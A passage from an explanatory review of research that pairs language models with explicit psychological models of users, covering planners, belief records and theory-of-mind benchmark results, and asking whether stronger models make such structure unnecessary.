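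An assistant that always makes the suggestion most likely to succeed may learn too little about its user. Zhu and colleagues' planner accounts for how the user might respond to a suggestion and what it could suggest next. In simulations, it did better than planners that ignored the burden of checking suggestions or planned only one step ahead, as long as checking was the main obstacle.

The simulated users were programs that followed the formula. Real users may grow tired of suggestions they are likely to reject, and the formula leaves this out. The table also treats the user's preferences as known. If they are unknown, a rejection might mean that the suggestion was too hard to check or that the user didn't like it. The assistant would need to vary size and quality separately to find out which.

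### The case for explicit models

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Katherine Collins and colleagues argue in general terms for combining learned and psychological models. They want AI systems to be "thought partners" that understand the user, that the user can understand, and that share with the user an accurate picture of the world. They argue that engineers should build these qualities in, because qualities that emerge from training on ever more human text may be brittle.

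Collins and colleagues would combine language models with explicit models of the task and the user. The user model would include the user's goals, beliefs that may be false, and limits on time and memory. A partner for a novelist would also need a model of what readers expect and how they are likely to interpret the story. The paper recommends writing these models as probabilistic programs, which the machine can revise as the user learns or changes their mind.

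This is a proposal, not an experimental result, and its case for doubting language models is based on systems from 2024 or earlier. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that some cognitive scientists may reject the theories behind their toolkit, but they think the methods are still useful for engineering. That may be true of a rough model that a machine keeps checking, but it is less convincing for a model used to infer what people want, because a false theory can fit the data perfectly, as in the drinks machine example.

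Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division of labour in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. A language model would suggest interpretations of what a person says and does, and a separate record would store each interpretation with its evidence, uncertainty and history. Suppose a personal assistant has noted that its user refuses evening meetings. If the record shows that the refusals began in a week when the user's child was ill, the assistant can treat them as a temporary constraint and ask about it later. The user could also find the entry and correct it.

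### Will better language models make the structure unnecessary?

Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps for a while and then holds systems back. If that is true of these structures, they should add less to stronger language models. The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks from Qian and colleagues' experiments.

| Language model | Alone | With UserHarness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
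| Qwen3-14B | 45.9% | 95.0% | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 92.3% | 42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.6% | 95.1% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 95.6% | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 16 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the language model's own score rises. This is partly inevitable, because the rules bring every model to about the same level. Some of the largest gain may also have little to do with understanding people. Qwen3-14B on its own scored 6% on one benchmark where the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 55%, which suggests the larger model had trouble with the format.

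AutoToM's lead has also narrowed, from 19 points over GPT-4o to 8.5 over OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering. According to Paper Notes' *AutoToM*, a summary of the final version, o3-mini scored 73.9% without AutoToM. But AutoToM was still using GPT-4o, and might also have improved with a better language model.

For stories in more varied language, a good prompt can be enough by itself. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list, before answering, what the person had seen, believed and wanted, it scored 98.3% on the benchmark where their rules alone had failed, compared with 97.7% when it used UserHarness.

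Yi and colleagues' results give the objection less support. On household searches, PDDL-MIND added 27 points to GPT-4o's score and 22 to that of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on conversations that people join and leave, it added 33 points for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude. The newer model was worse at keeping track of who had heard what, so it had more room to improve. All these language models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may need less help.

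Even if a language model no longer needs the structure to answer correctly, an engineer may still want it to check the answer. The engineer can inspect AutoToM's estimate of Kavya's goal, ROTE's program for a patrol, or a record of the beliefs an assistant attributes to its user. Better language models should also write better programs and suggest better hypotheses, so they may improve combined systems instead of replacing them. Such systems could still fit Sutton's view, because people would no longer be writing the psychological models by hand.

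The benchmarks can't show which design makes the better partner. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that higher scores on fixed theory-of-mind tests do not always lead to better performance in live interaction with people. Mirsky and colleagues call for tests of whether a partner model improves anticipation, clarification and recovery from misunderstanding, over time and with different people. For an assistant working with Ana, the programmer in the earlier example, these tests would measure how often it notices that she has missed a change, whether it asks her when it is unsure, and how quickly it recovers after wrongly assuming she knew about it.
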